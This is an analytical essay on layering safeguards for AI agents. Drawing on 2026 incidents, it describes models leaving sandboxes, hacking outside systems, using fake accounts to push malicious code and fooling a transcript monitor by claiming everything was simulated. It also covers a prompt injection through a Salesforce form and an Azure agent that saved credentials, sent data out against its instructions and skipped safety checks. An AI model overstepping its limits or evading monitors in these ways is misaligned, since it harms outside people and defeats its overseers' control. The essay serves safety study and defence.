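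Giving the model an explicit way to quit worked much better. Anthropic told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and gave it a command to do so. In every replay from the point where its target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns. This fits the earlier experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues, in which agents were safer when told to quit if they could not act safely. It also suggests that the model had persisted partly because the task gave it no acceptable way to fail.

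All these replays began partway through a run in which the model had already misbehaved, and other models graded most of the results. The differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

Anthropic was also investigating its own models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, signed an agreement with the company for wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had already published a separate investigation of OpenAI's incident in August.

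METR had much less access for another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's internal report for August. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can't discover much that the company missed, even if the company redacts nothing.

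### How much the model's disposition matters

Anthropic then built new simulated tests to compare models from the start of a task. One was a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model took a step such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. A second test gave models ordinary coding and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of a sandbox.

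| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, the fall from 82% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is mostly a recovery from Mythos 5's unusually bad result, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates than either Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. The sandbox test gives better evidence of progress across generations. In that test, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do so.

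The percentages do not predict how often these models would cause harm in use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the tasks had no legitimate solution. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. A model that behaves badly only when it is actually in a simulation is harmless, but the incidents showed that a model can easily mistake the real internet for a simulation.

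Training probably explains much of the difference between Mythos 5 and its successors. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other did not, and it was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing those exercises was a mistake.

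In a follow-up, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises of this kind. In simulated tests, that copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. This is better evidence about cause than a comparison between model generations, because both versions came from the same starting point.

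Training can also make models more willing to attack other systems. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of OpenAI's incident and made the break-ins easy, so that the test measured willingness more than skill. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating attacked it in 38% of runs.

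The most recent figures come from a sandbox that Anthropic weakened on purpose (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. A weak sandbox can therefore fail more than twelve times as often with one model as with another, which is a strong reason to care about training even where a deployer has a sandbox.

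Part of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If a model avoids crossing boundaries because it suspects a test, the 3.1% could understate how often it would cross them in real use.

The same uncertainty arose in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, again without the usual cyber safeguards. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious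 Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they realised they were being tested.

The institute had deliberately left internet access open, so no sandbox failed in that incident. The 21% of runs that went wrong therefore show what Mythos 5 could do when a deployer relied on it to stay within the exercise.

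### Which classifiers would have stopped the Claude models

Anthropic also ran its production safeguards over the three incidents from the July report to see what they would have blocked.

| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |
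| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident |

The cyber classifiers did best partly because they are broad. They flagged the opening instructions, which described an offensive hacking exercise, so they would have stopped the tests before the models did anything wrong. This is acceptable in a public product, but it makes the classifiers unusable in tests that measure hacking ability. When Anthropic ran them on the actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session.

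Auto mode would probably have stopped the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 incidents. In limited replays, Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again, but the classifier usually blocked those too. Three denials in a row would have brought in a person. Auto mode mostly missed the third incident, perhaps because its instructions allow intended hacking exercises and the research model's actions looked like one.

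The transcript monitor missed Mythos 5 because it read the model's reasoning, which contained repeated claims that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%. This supports the decision to hide the agent's commentary from auto mode's classifier. But removing the reasoning would have made the monitor miss the research model, whose actions alone did not show that it had harmed anybody. A deployer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whatever either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

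Anthropic has since built monitors to catch sandbox escapes in real time, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But it built them after studying the incidents, so a different kind of failure would be a harder test.

### Smaller breaches in ordinary work

Models also crossed less dramatic boundaries. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour:

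- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting round limits in the tool that Claude used to fetch web pages

Some cases involved the websites of American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and considers them significantly less severe than the earlier incidents. They matter here because some arose in Anthropic's internal use of Claude, where a complete ban on internet access would often make the agent useless. Anthropic did cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

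The fetching tool may have enforced its rule as written while Claude found another way to the same page. An agent that understood and respected the purpose of the limit would not have looked for one.

### Several layers instead of one

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and added a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the tool call runs, end the task and alert a person. It also moved its riskier internal hacking tests into stronger sandboxes. A review of recent internal tests had found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a breach of an outside system.

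Anthropic now asks partners who test models with reduced safeguards to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. They should first have the model itself look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, to test the boundary against the capabilities of the agent it has to contain. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look for solutions outside the sandbox.

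The prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase boundaries as instructions instead of claims. If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the claim "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and an agent that trusts the claim has a reason to treat the real internet as a simulation. The change takes no extra work and removes one source of confusion, but the experiment with scope reminders gives little reason to rely on wording alone.

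OpenAI made similar changes. It paused some training, added stronger isolation, and expanded the training that rewards models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

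The new containment soon failed too. On September 20, an agent working on a search exercise used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent blocks. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November.

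OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline, behind three layers: a sandbox with restricted permissions, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. Groups of its strongest models continually try to get past these layers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, an October account, says the models' findings covered escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, among other subjects. A single inspection would not be enough, because the software and the models keep changing.

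OpenAI also monitors all use of frontier models in research and automatically stops a job when it detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system fails. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started checking, so stopping jobs automatically may matter more than halting output within 35 seconds of a decision.

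These strict limits apply during research, when OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Before a public release, employees start using the model for real work, and it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, 日本時事新聞 reports. The company requires alignment tests before the change and continues to monitor the model afterwards, but can no longer keep it in a sealed environment.

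## The argument for ranking safeguards by dependence on the model's compliance

In the summer of 2026 the boundary was the part that failed, which may look like a poor advertisement for relying on boundaries. But the case for putting enforced limits first does not need them to be perfect. It goes like this:

1. An instruction and a trained disposition both work by influencing what the model chooses to do.
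2. Anything that changes the model's choices can therefore defeat both at once.
3. An enforced limit applies to an action whatever the model chose, and for whatever reason.
4. Engineers can test a limit by itself, without waiting for the model to misbehave.
5. Protection against the worst harms should survive a failure of the model's choices.
6. So an enforced limit should carry the rules that matter most.

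Instructions and training share a weak point. A planted command that the model accepts gets past both, and so can a mistaken belief. In some of the 2026 incidents, for example, the model believed that the real internet was a simulation. Instructions and training don't always fail together, though, because compaction can remove an instruction but not a trained habit.

Enforced limits are easier to test than a model's compliance. An article from O'Reilly, a technical publisher, uses payments as an example. Spotting a disguised malicious instruction is an open-ended problem because attackers can keep inventing disguises, while checking whether a transfer exceeds a dollar limit has a definite answer. A tester can also send forbidden calls directly to the limit. If the limit blocks all 300 calls in a test, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, since a limit that failed 1% of the time would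 pass such a test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). This holds only for calls like the ones tested. A permission check behaves the same way in a test as in use, but a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

Requiring safeguards to work even when the model makes bad choices is a value judgement. A company that could not survive losing its database would want such safeguards, but one that cared only about its average number of mistakes might do better to spend its money on a better model.

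### A simple model of the harm

One can write the expected number of harms as

$$\text{harms} = N \times a \times b$$

where *N* is the number of tasks that tempt the agent to do something forbidden, *a* is the chance that it tries, and *b* is the chance that the boundary lets the attempt through. For *a*, one can borrow the rates that Shang and colleagues measured in their threat episodes: 0.148 for an agent with the policy in its prompt and 0.985 for one without it. There is no comparable measurement for *b*, so the values below are invented.

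| Harms in 10,000 tempting tasks | No boundary (*b* = 1) | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the policy (*a* = 0.148) | 1,480 | 148 | 15 |
| Agent without the policy (*a* = 0.985) | 9,850 | 985 | 99 |

When *b* is 0.01, an agent that has never seen the policy causes 99 harms behind the boundary, while an agent that has the policy but no boundary causes 1,480. Even an agent that tried something forbidden on every task would cause only 100 harms behind the boundary.

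However, this result depends on the value chosen for *b*. Because *a* and *b* are multiplied, a tenfold improvement in either has the same effect. A boundary alone is more effective than an instruction alone only if it lets through less than about 15% of attempts (0.148 ÷ 0.985). A read-only credential should easily meet that threshold for deletions, but a list of forbidden commands might not.

Deployers often don't know *b*. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has misconfigured the boundary so badly that it stops nothing, and that otherwise *b* is 0.01. The expected value of *b* is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, and the expected number of harms rises to 88 with the policy and 586 without it. Most of those harms come from the 5% of deployments with a misconfigured boundary, where the instruction alone reduces the expected number of harms from 9,850 to 1,480.

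The value of *b* also depends on what is trying to get past the boundary, as well as on the boundary itself. A rule in code stops every attempt it covers and none that it doesn't, so its failures aren't random. If a deployer has closed 99 of 100 equally likely routes to a deletion, an agent that takes one of the 100 by accident gets through 1% of the time, while an attacker who knows about the open route gets through every time.

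A more skilled model can have the same effect. If a new model behaves better than the old one, so that *a* falls from 0.148 to 0.05, but is also better at finding gaps, so that *b* rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the number of harms rises from 15 to 25. As *b* approaches 1, the formula approaches *N* × *a*, leaving the model's disposition as the only safeguard.

### Li and Zhao's stronger claim

Under the numbered argument, training can still contribute a lot to safety. In June 2026, Li and Zhao made a much stronger claim, that safety in actions cannot be put into a model's weights at all.

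They begin with where the harm lies. Disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it from the text. The command `delete_user(7731)` is different, because there is nothing objectionable in the words, and the harm depends on whether the user allowed the deletion. If auth(*x*) is the authority that an action *x* uses, and *A* is the authority that the user granted, the action is within bounds when

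$$\text{auth}(x) \subseteq A$$

or in other words, when the grant includes everything the action draws on. Li and Zhao call this restraint. A good action must also accomplish what the user wanted and be free of control by an outsider.

The definition exposes a flaw in the usual way of scoring safety, which records only whether an agent refused. Two agents that accept a harmless request to tidy a folder get the same score, even if one uses a tool limited to that folder and the other uses a tool with control over the whole account.

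Li and Zhao then argue that *A* is missing from the text the model reads. Training can only change how a model turns inputs into outputs, so they think it can teach surface cues at best. They conclude that software outside the model, which holds the grant, must compare auth(*x*) with *A*. They also treat the damage done by some defence training as a reason to remove such defences from the model.

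If two users type the same request but have granted the model different authority, it receives the same input in both cases and can't fit its behaviour to each user. It could still act well by taking only the actions that both grants would allow, or by prompting the user for the missing grant, which would then be part of its input.

The main problem is that the argument draws a conclusion about the model's input from a fact about its output. Li and Zhao show that *A* does not appear in the action the model writes, but it may still appear in what the model reads, and a deployer can often write it there. Doing so sharply cut violations in the test by Shang and colleagues. People also delegate to one another in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues take their idea of authorisation from the law of agency, under which the most basic duty of anyone acting for someone else is to stay within the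 scope they were given.

### Telling and training agents to use less authority

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested part of this directly. They gave eight models 544 tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones, all of which could do the job. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal HR form or write directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, but a second call to the same tool worked.

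In some runs the researchers labelled each tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. In others they told the agent to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent turned to a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones:

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
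| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Labels that gave only a response time did not lower the rate for any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege. But the privilege labels mostly delayed the escalation. In one run with labels, Qwen3.5 tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and used a powerful tool anyway. When it also had the instruction, it retried the first tool, and this time it worked.

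With both, Qwen3.5 still used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of tasks, down from 77.2%. It completed 51.1% of tasks without one, up from 18.8%. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as a low-effort complement to enforcement and warn against relying on them alone. That seems right, though the result also counts against the claim that the model lacks the information it needs, since the models used much less authority when given that information.

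Training can help too. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), who created these 544 tasks, first tried ordinary safety training on two small models. It taught them to refuse harmful requests but did little to improve their choice of tools. One model's harmfulness score on AgentHarm fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of choosing needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. So far this supports Li and Zhao, since learning to refuse evidently didn't teach the models much restraint in choosing tools.

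The researchers then trained models to show restraint, first with examples of choosing the narrower tool after comparing what each one could do, and then by rewarding them most for finishing tasks without escalating. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool use barely changed. Training can therefore give a model a preference for using less authority, though its weights can't hold the details of what one user has allowed. At 27%, the rate is still far too high for this training to protect anything valuable.

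Li and Zhao's own evidence doesn't fit their explanation especially well either. They cite *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark they both helped build. *FORTIS* gave ten models a written guide to a type of task and asked them to pick tools from a long list. The models failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of requests. The benchmark deliberately hid each tool's privilege level, so these rates are weak evidence of how a model would behave with that information. It also scored strictly, counting any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged.

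The failure rate reached 96.0% on requests where the guide explicitly stated which actions it permitted. The models were given the limit and still chose tools beyond it, so missing information can't explain the result. This is a better argument for enforcement than the one Li and Zhao give, because it suggests that telling a model its limits is often not enough.

They also overstate how uniform the failures are. They write that models abstain in under 1.5% of cases and otherwise err towards more authority. In the *FORTIS* results for choosing tools, that figure holds for only six of the ten models, and GPT-5.4 gave an empty or unusable answer 22.8% of the time.

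Software outside the model also needs to know *A*. Anyone who can write the grant down for the software can usually put it in the prompt too, and if nobody can write it down, the software has nothing to check against. Li and Zhao list this among their open problems, and it may be harder than it sounds. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Roughly 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data such as mail and files, had no single smallest set of permissions. Different minimal sets would each do the job, and they always authorised different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. The instruction "grant the least privilege" therefore sometimes has several answers, and a person has to pick one.

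### The comparison with workplace safety

Safety engineers have ranked protections in a similar way for a long time. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, puts five kinds of protection in order of preference:

| Level | Workplace example | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Don't give the agent the tool |
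| Substitution | Use a plant-based ink instead of a solvent-based one | Use a safer tool or a safer model |
| Engineering controls | Install a barrier or ventilation | Add a sandbox or a gate in fixed code |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and limit access to dangerous areas | Write instructions |
| Protective equipment | Provide gloves | No close equivalent |

In its hierarchy of workplace hazard controls, the CDC prefers the top three (elimination, substitution and engineering controls) because they work "without significant human interaction". Administrative controls and protective equipment need continual effort from workers and supervisors. The argument for ranking AI safeguards by how much they depend on the model's compliance applies the same reasoning to the model instead of the worker.

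Evidence from workplaces supports the ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies and found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did. These controls worked best when they did not depend on a "decision-to-use" at the worksite. Safety training was ineffective without other measures, although the reviewers caution that it still has an essential function alongside them. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the search ended in 2015.

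The analogy breaks down because an AI agent's model is both the hazard and the one following the rules, whereas in a print shop the solvent is the hazard and the worker follows the rules. Training a worker leaves the solvent as dangerous as before, but training a model changes the hazard itself, so the table has no obvious row for training a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should justify the safety of their systems, also puts eliminating hazards first and gives training on human ratings as its example. It acknowledges that harmful output and jailbreaks remain possible afterwards, so "elimination" overstates the effect. Still, someone who followed the hierarchy literally could put training near the top.

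Replacing one model with another also counts as substitution, and the weakened-sandbox tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 showed that it can make a large difference.

The CDC says the best engineering controls stop users from modifying or interfering with them, which is good advice for anyone whose agent can edit its own settings. But a factory rarely has to plan for a hazard that can find an unknown flaw in the equipment, as an AI agent might. No comparable review of 100 studies exists for AI agents either, so the workplace evidence makes the ranking plausible but doesn't show that it holds for agents.

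### Objections and replies

Some harm comes from what an agent writes, and no permission setting can block only the defamatory emails. Li and Zhao accept this and rely on the model to avoid such harms. This exception covers more than it seems to, because an agent that sends a message or posts a comment is acting and writing at the same time. The best reply is that the argument ranks safeguards only for rules that a limit can express, so where no limit could catch the harm, there is no safeguard to rank above training.

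An agent can also do harm with legitimate permissions, as in the test by Shang and colleagues. The usual response is to check the details of each call as well as which tool it uses. In the O'Reilly article's example, an agent may approve invoices of up to $50,000 from listed vendors, and a person must confirm anything over $10,000. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, the software rejects the attempt, no matter how strongly the instruction affected the model.

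This works only when the action arrives in a structured form. If an email asks the company to "wire them their balance", the model can extract an amount, but the software should check it against the company's records. Even then, an instruction to pay a listed vendor $9,000 for work it never did might pass every check in the example. For decisions that no rule captures, such as whether an email is a phishing attempt, the article relies instead on making actions reversible and having people review the larger ones.

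It also rules out using another language model as the check, because an attacker could fool that one too. This is too strict for rules that nobody can write as code. A second model can be fooled, but it doesn't have to read the same material as the agent. Auto mode's classifier also caught most of the dangerous commands that human testers approved.

A boundary can fail without anyone noticing. In September 2025, researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. An attacker could put instructions in the description field of a web form. When an employee later asked the agent to process the form, the agent also followed those instructions and sent customer data to an outside server. Salesforce's restriction worked as designed, allowing data to go only to domains on a trusted list, but the list was out of date. One domain on it had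 expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars.

An agent's good behaviour can hide a broken limit. If an agent attempts something forbidden on one task in a thousand, it will test the limit only ten times in 10,000 tasks, so a fault may go unnoticed for months. O'Reilly's article warns that each uneventful day makes the next risky connection feel safer. Engineers can test a limit directly, and should keep doing so after it has passed once, as the CDC advises for workplace controls. This is a fair answer to the objection, but it means that limits need permanent maintenance after they are installed.

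Limits also make agents harder to use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes the usual choice as one between too much authority and too much friction, and predicts that users will approve broad increases in authority just to get on with their work. This friction is also a safety problem. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that the more burdensome a safeguard is, the stronger the incentive to do without it. In the harm formula, a limit that an annoyed user has switched off has a *b* of 1.

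Enforced limits are not always a heavy burden, though. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that enforcing policies in simulated customer service raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. In other tests in the same paper, agents with only written instructions leaked data in all five attack trials. According to the CDC, workplace engineering controls can cost more at first but tend to cost less to run, and the best ones don't make the work harder. For agents, the burden probably depends on how easily someone can say in advance what the task requires. It is small for a refund limit and large for a fixed list of everything a coding agent may touch.

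### Containment as a supplement

Another school of thought focuses on the model's disposition. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between controlling what an AI system can do and shaping what it wants, and recommended control only as a supplement. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had gone further in 1993 and called confinement impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to freedom.

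Both were writing about machines far more capable than people, and most deployers have a more modest problem, but the harm formula supports the same conclusion. If models get better at finding gaps faster than engineers close them, *b* rises towards 1 and the boundary adds less protection, so a ranking that is right for today's agents could be wrong for later ones. OpenAI's models had already found one such gap in 2026, a previously unknown flaw in a package service.

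Defenders of limits have two good answers. First, some limits are much harder to defeat than others because they remove a power instead of guarding it. An agent can search a sandbox for flaws, but it has far fewer ways to get a payment key stored on a machine it cannot contact. Second, skill makes dispositions harder to trust too. Dung and Mai warn that some alignment methods may work only up to a certain level of capability. A more capable model may also be better at recognising tests, in which case its measured *a* could be lower than its real one. Rising skill is therefore a reason to be less confident in both limits and dispositions, and doesn't justify moving a rule from the boundary to the model.

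Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, conclude from recent incidents that agents need both better aligned models and controls over their tools and access. This is consistent with the ranking. Someone can believe that containment will never be enough for very capable systems and still want today's payment limit enforced in software. The two views conflict only if someone uses the limit to justify deploying a badly behaved model, or uses the model's good behaviour to justify leaving out the limit.

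### Independence and effectiveness

Ranking safeguards by how little they depend on the model is different from ranking them by how well they work. The case for independence is strongest when a deployer already has one safeguard and wants to add another. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide, in which case nine of the ten add no protection.

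The same arithmetic can favour a safeguard that fails more often. In an invented example, an instruction fails in 15% of threat episodes, and a deployer can add either better training or a crude limit. The training would fail in only 5% of episodes, but the instruction would fail in all of those too, because the same misunderstandings cause both failures. Together they would fail 5% of the time. The limit would let through 20% of attempts, but for reasons unrelated to the model, so the instruction and limit together would fail 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of the time. The limit therefore helps more, even though it fails four times as often as the training. For this reason, Dung and Mai suggest that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in unusual circumstances to one that fails less often but in the same circumstances as other methods.

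A safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's compliance can still work badly. In the main test by Shang and colleagues, PolicyGuard-4B, a separate model built to check calls against a policy, let a violation through in 32.5% of threat episodes, more than twice the rate of the agent that only had the policy in its prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, doing the same job, let one through in 10.5%, about a third of PolicyGuard's rate. A ranking by dependence on compliance would put the two guards level, because neither needs the agent's cooperation.

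A limit that does not depend on the model may still fail for the same reason as the instructions, because the same people often write both. PocketOS did not know how much its token could do, so it had no reason to restrict the token or warn the agent about it.

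## How deployers combine the three

A deployer can use all three kinds of safeguard on the same agent, but has to decide which rules to assign to each. Several government agencies and industry groups published advice on this in 2026. They largely agree about enforced limits but disagree about how much to trust the model.

### What the guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six national cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, publishes the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5. AWS specialists wrote a third guide with the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises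 it. The table compares these with the June brief from the Frontier Model Forum.

| Guidance | Instructions | Training and model-based checks | Enforced limits | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANS and AWS | Not a security control | "The model is never the control" | Refuse every tool call that no rule permits | All high-impact actions |
| IMDA | Help the agent plan and ask for clarification | Useful where fixed rules are hard to write | Preferred for higher-risk actions | High-stakes or irreversible actions |
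| Frontier Model Forum | The system prompt outweighs outside text | Train the model to prioritise security, and add classifiers | Restrict tools, files and network access | High-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Six cyber agencies | Explicit "do-not-do" rules | Practice in simulated environments, including attacks | Constraints the agent cannot override | High-impact actions, as the designers define them |

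The SANS and AWS guidance places the least trust in the model. It recommends that a company's existing access system filter records before the model reads them, so that the agent can't reveal anything its user couldn't have opened. It also recommends keeping backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them. At PocketOS, a single token gave access to both the database and its volume-level backups.

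IMDA favors moving rules out of prompts because different users write them inconsistently. It would replace an instruction not to use a tool with a setting that blocks the call, and would build required procedures into the workflow. But it accepts that model-based safeguards can work best against harmful content, which takes too many forms for a fixed rule to cover. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that fixed limits alone may not balance security and usefulness well.

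This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the SANS and AWS guidance is mainly about access to data and tools, where someone can usually write a rule that software can check. AWS also expects that the "security box" it puts around an agent may one day include other agents, which would make a model part of the control.

The larger disagreement is over what to delegate. The six agencies advise organisations to consider whether a simpler process would do, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out managing most people's inboxes. The SANS and AWS guidance allows high-impact actions with a person's approval, and lets low-impact actions run unattended when the system is confident about them.

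Some of the advice on limits needs qualification. Refusal by default, which Help Net Security describes as the part that holds when everything else fails, stops only the calls that no rule permits. The rules also have to cover amounts, dates and records, as the test by Shang and colleagues showed. Most of the real command deny lists in the study Rashidi cites were fragile, although the six agencies give deny lists as an example of a hard constraint. The agencies' advice to restrict agents to an approved list of tools is safer.

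The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, added interim advice in August after several incidents with AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For riskier uses, it recommended sandboxes and networks that refuse connections by default, but warned that agents may find weaknesses in these controls too. An organisation should therefore be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

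### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates and fixes problems in systems that companies run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Two Microsoft engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, described its design in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026). They assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, whether or not someone attacks it, and they trace each part of the design to something that went wrong.

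At first, the harness, the code the agent wrote and the credentials were all on one machine. During an early test, the agent's access token for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, expired. The agent read the harness's own source code, got a researcher to complete a new login, and saved the resulting credentials for reuse. Another time, it had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free public service that extracts text. This was against the instructions in its prompt, but no network restriction prevented it.

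Microsoft has since split the system in two. The agent's reasoning and the harness run in a trusted environment, while the code it writes runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. Inside the microVM, the agent can freely inspect files, start programs and install software. It can't read or change the software that sets its policies and manages its credentials, and the network boundary blocks outgoing connections by default.

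Tools inside the microVM still have to log in to outside services. Each tool receives a stand-in for a credential, called a handle, which is useless by itself. When a request leaves the microVM, a proxy checks it and replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential. A handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one approved operation. For example, an agent can't use a handle for pushing changes to one branch of a project to administer that project or reach another project.

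The handles don't protect secrets that the agent finds while working. In one investigation, the agent found a customer's credential in code, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes sensitive material from tool output before the model reads it, but the filter can remove only what it detects.

The fourth incident involved an action the agent had permission to take. Its instructions were to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When a logging service failed after the third check, the agent recalled a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown. Under the production rule that Mehta and Agarwal describe, the agent can read freely but needs a person's approval for any change, and the system blocks deletions.

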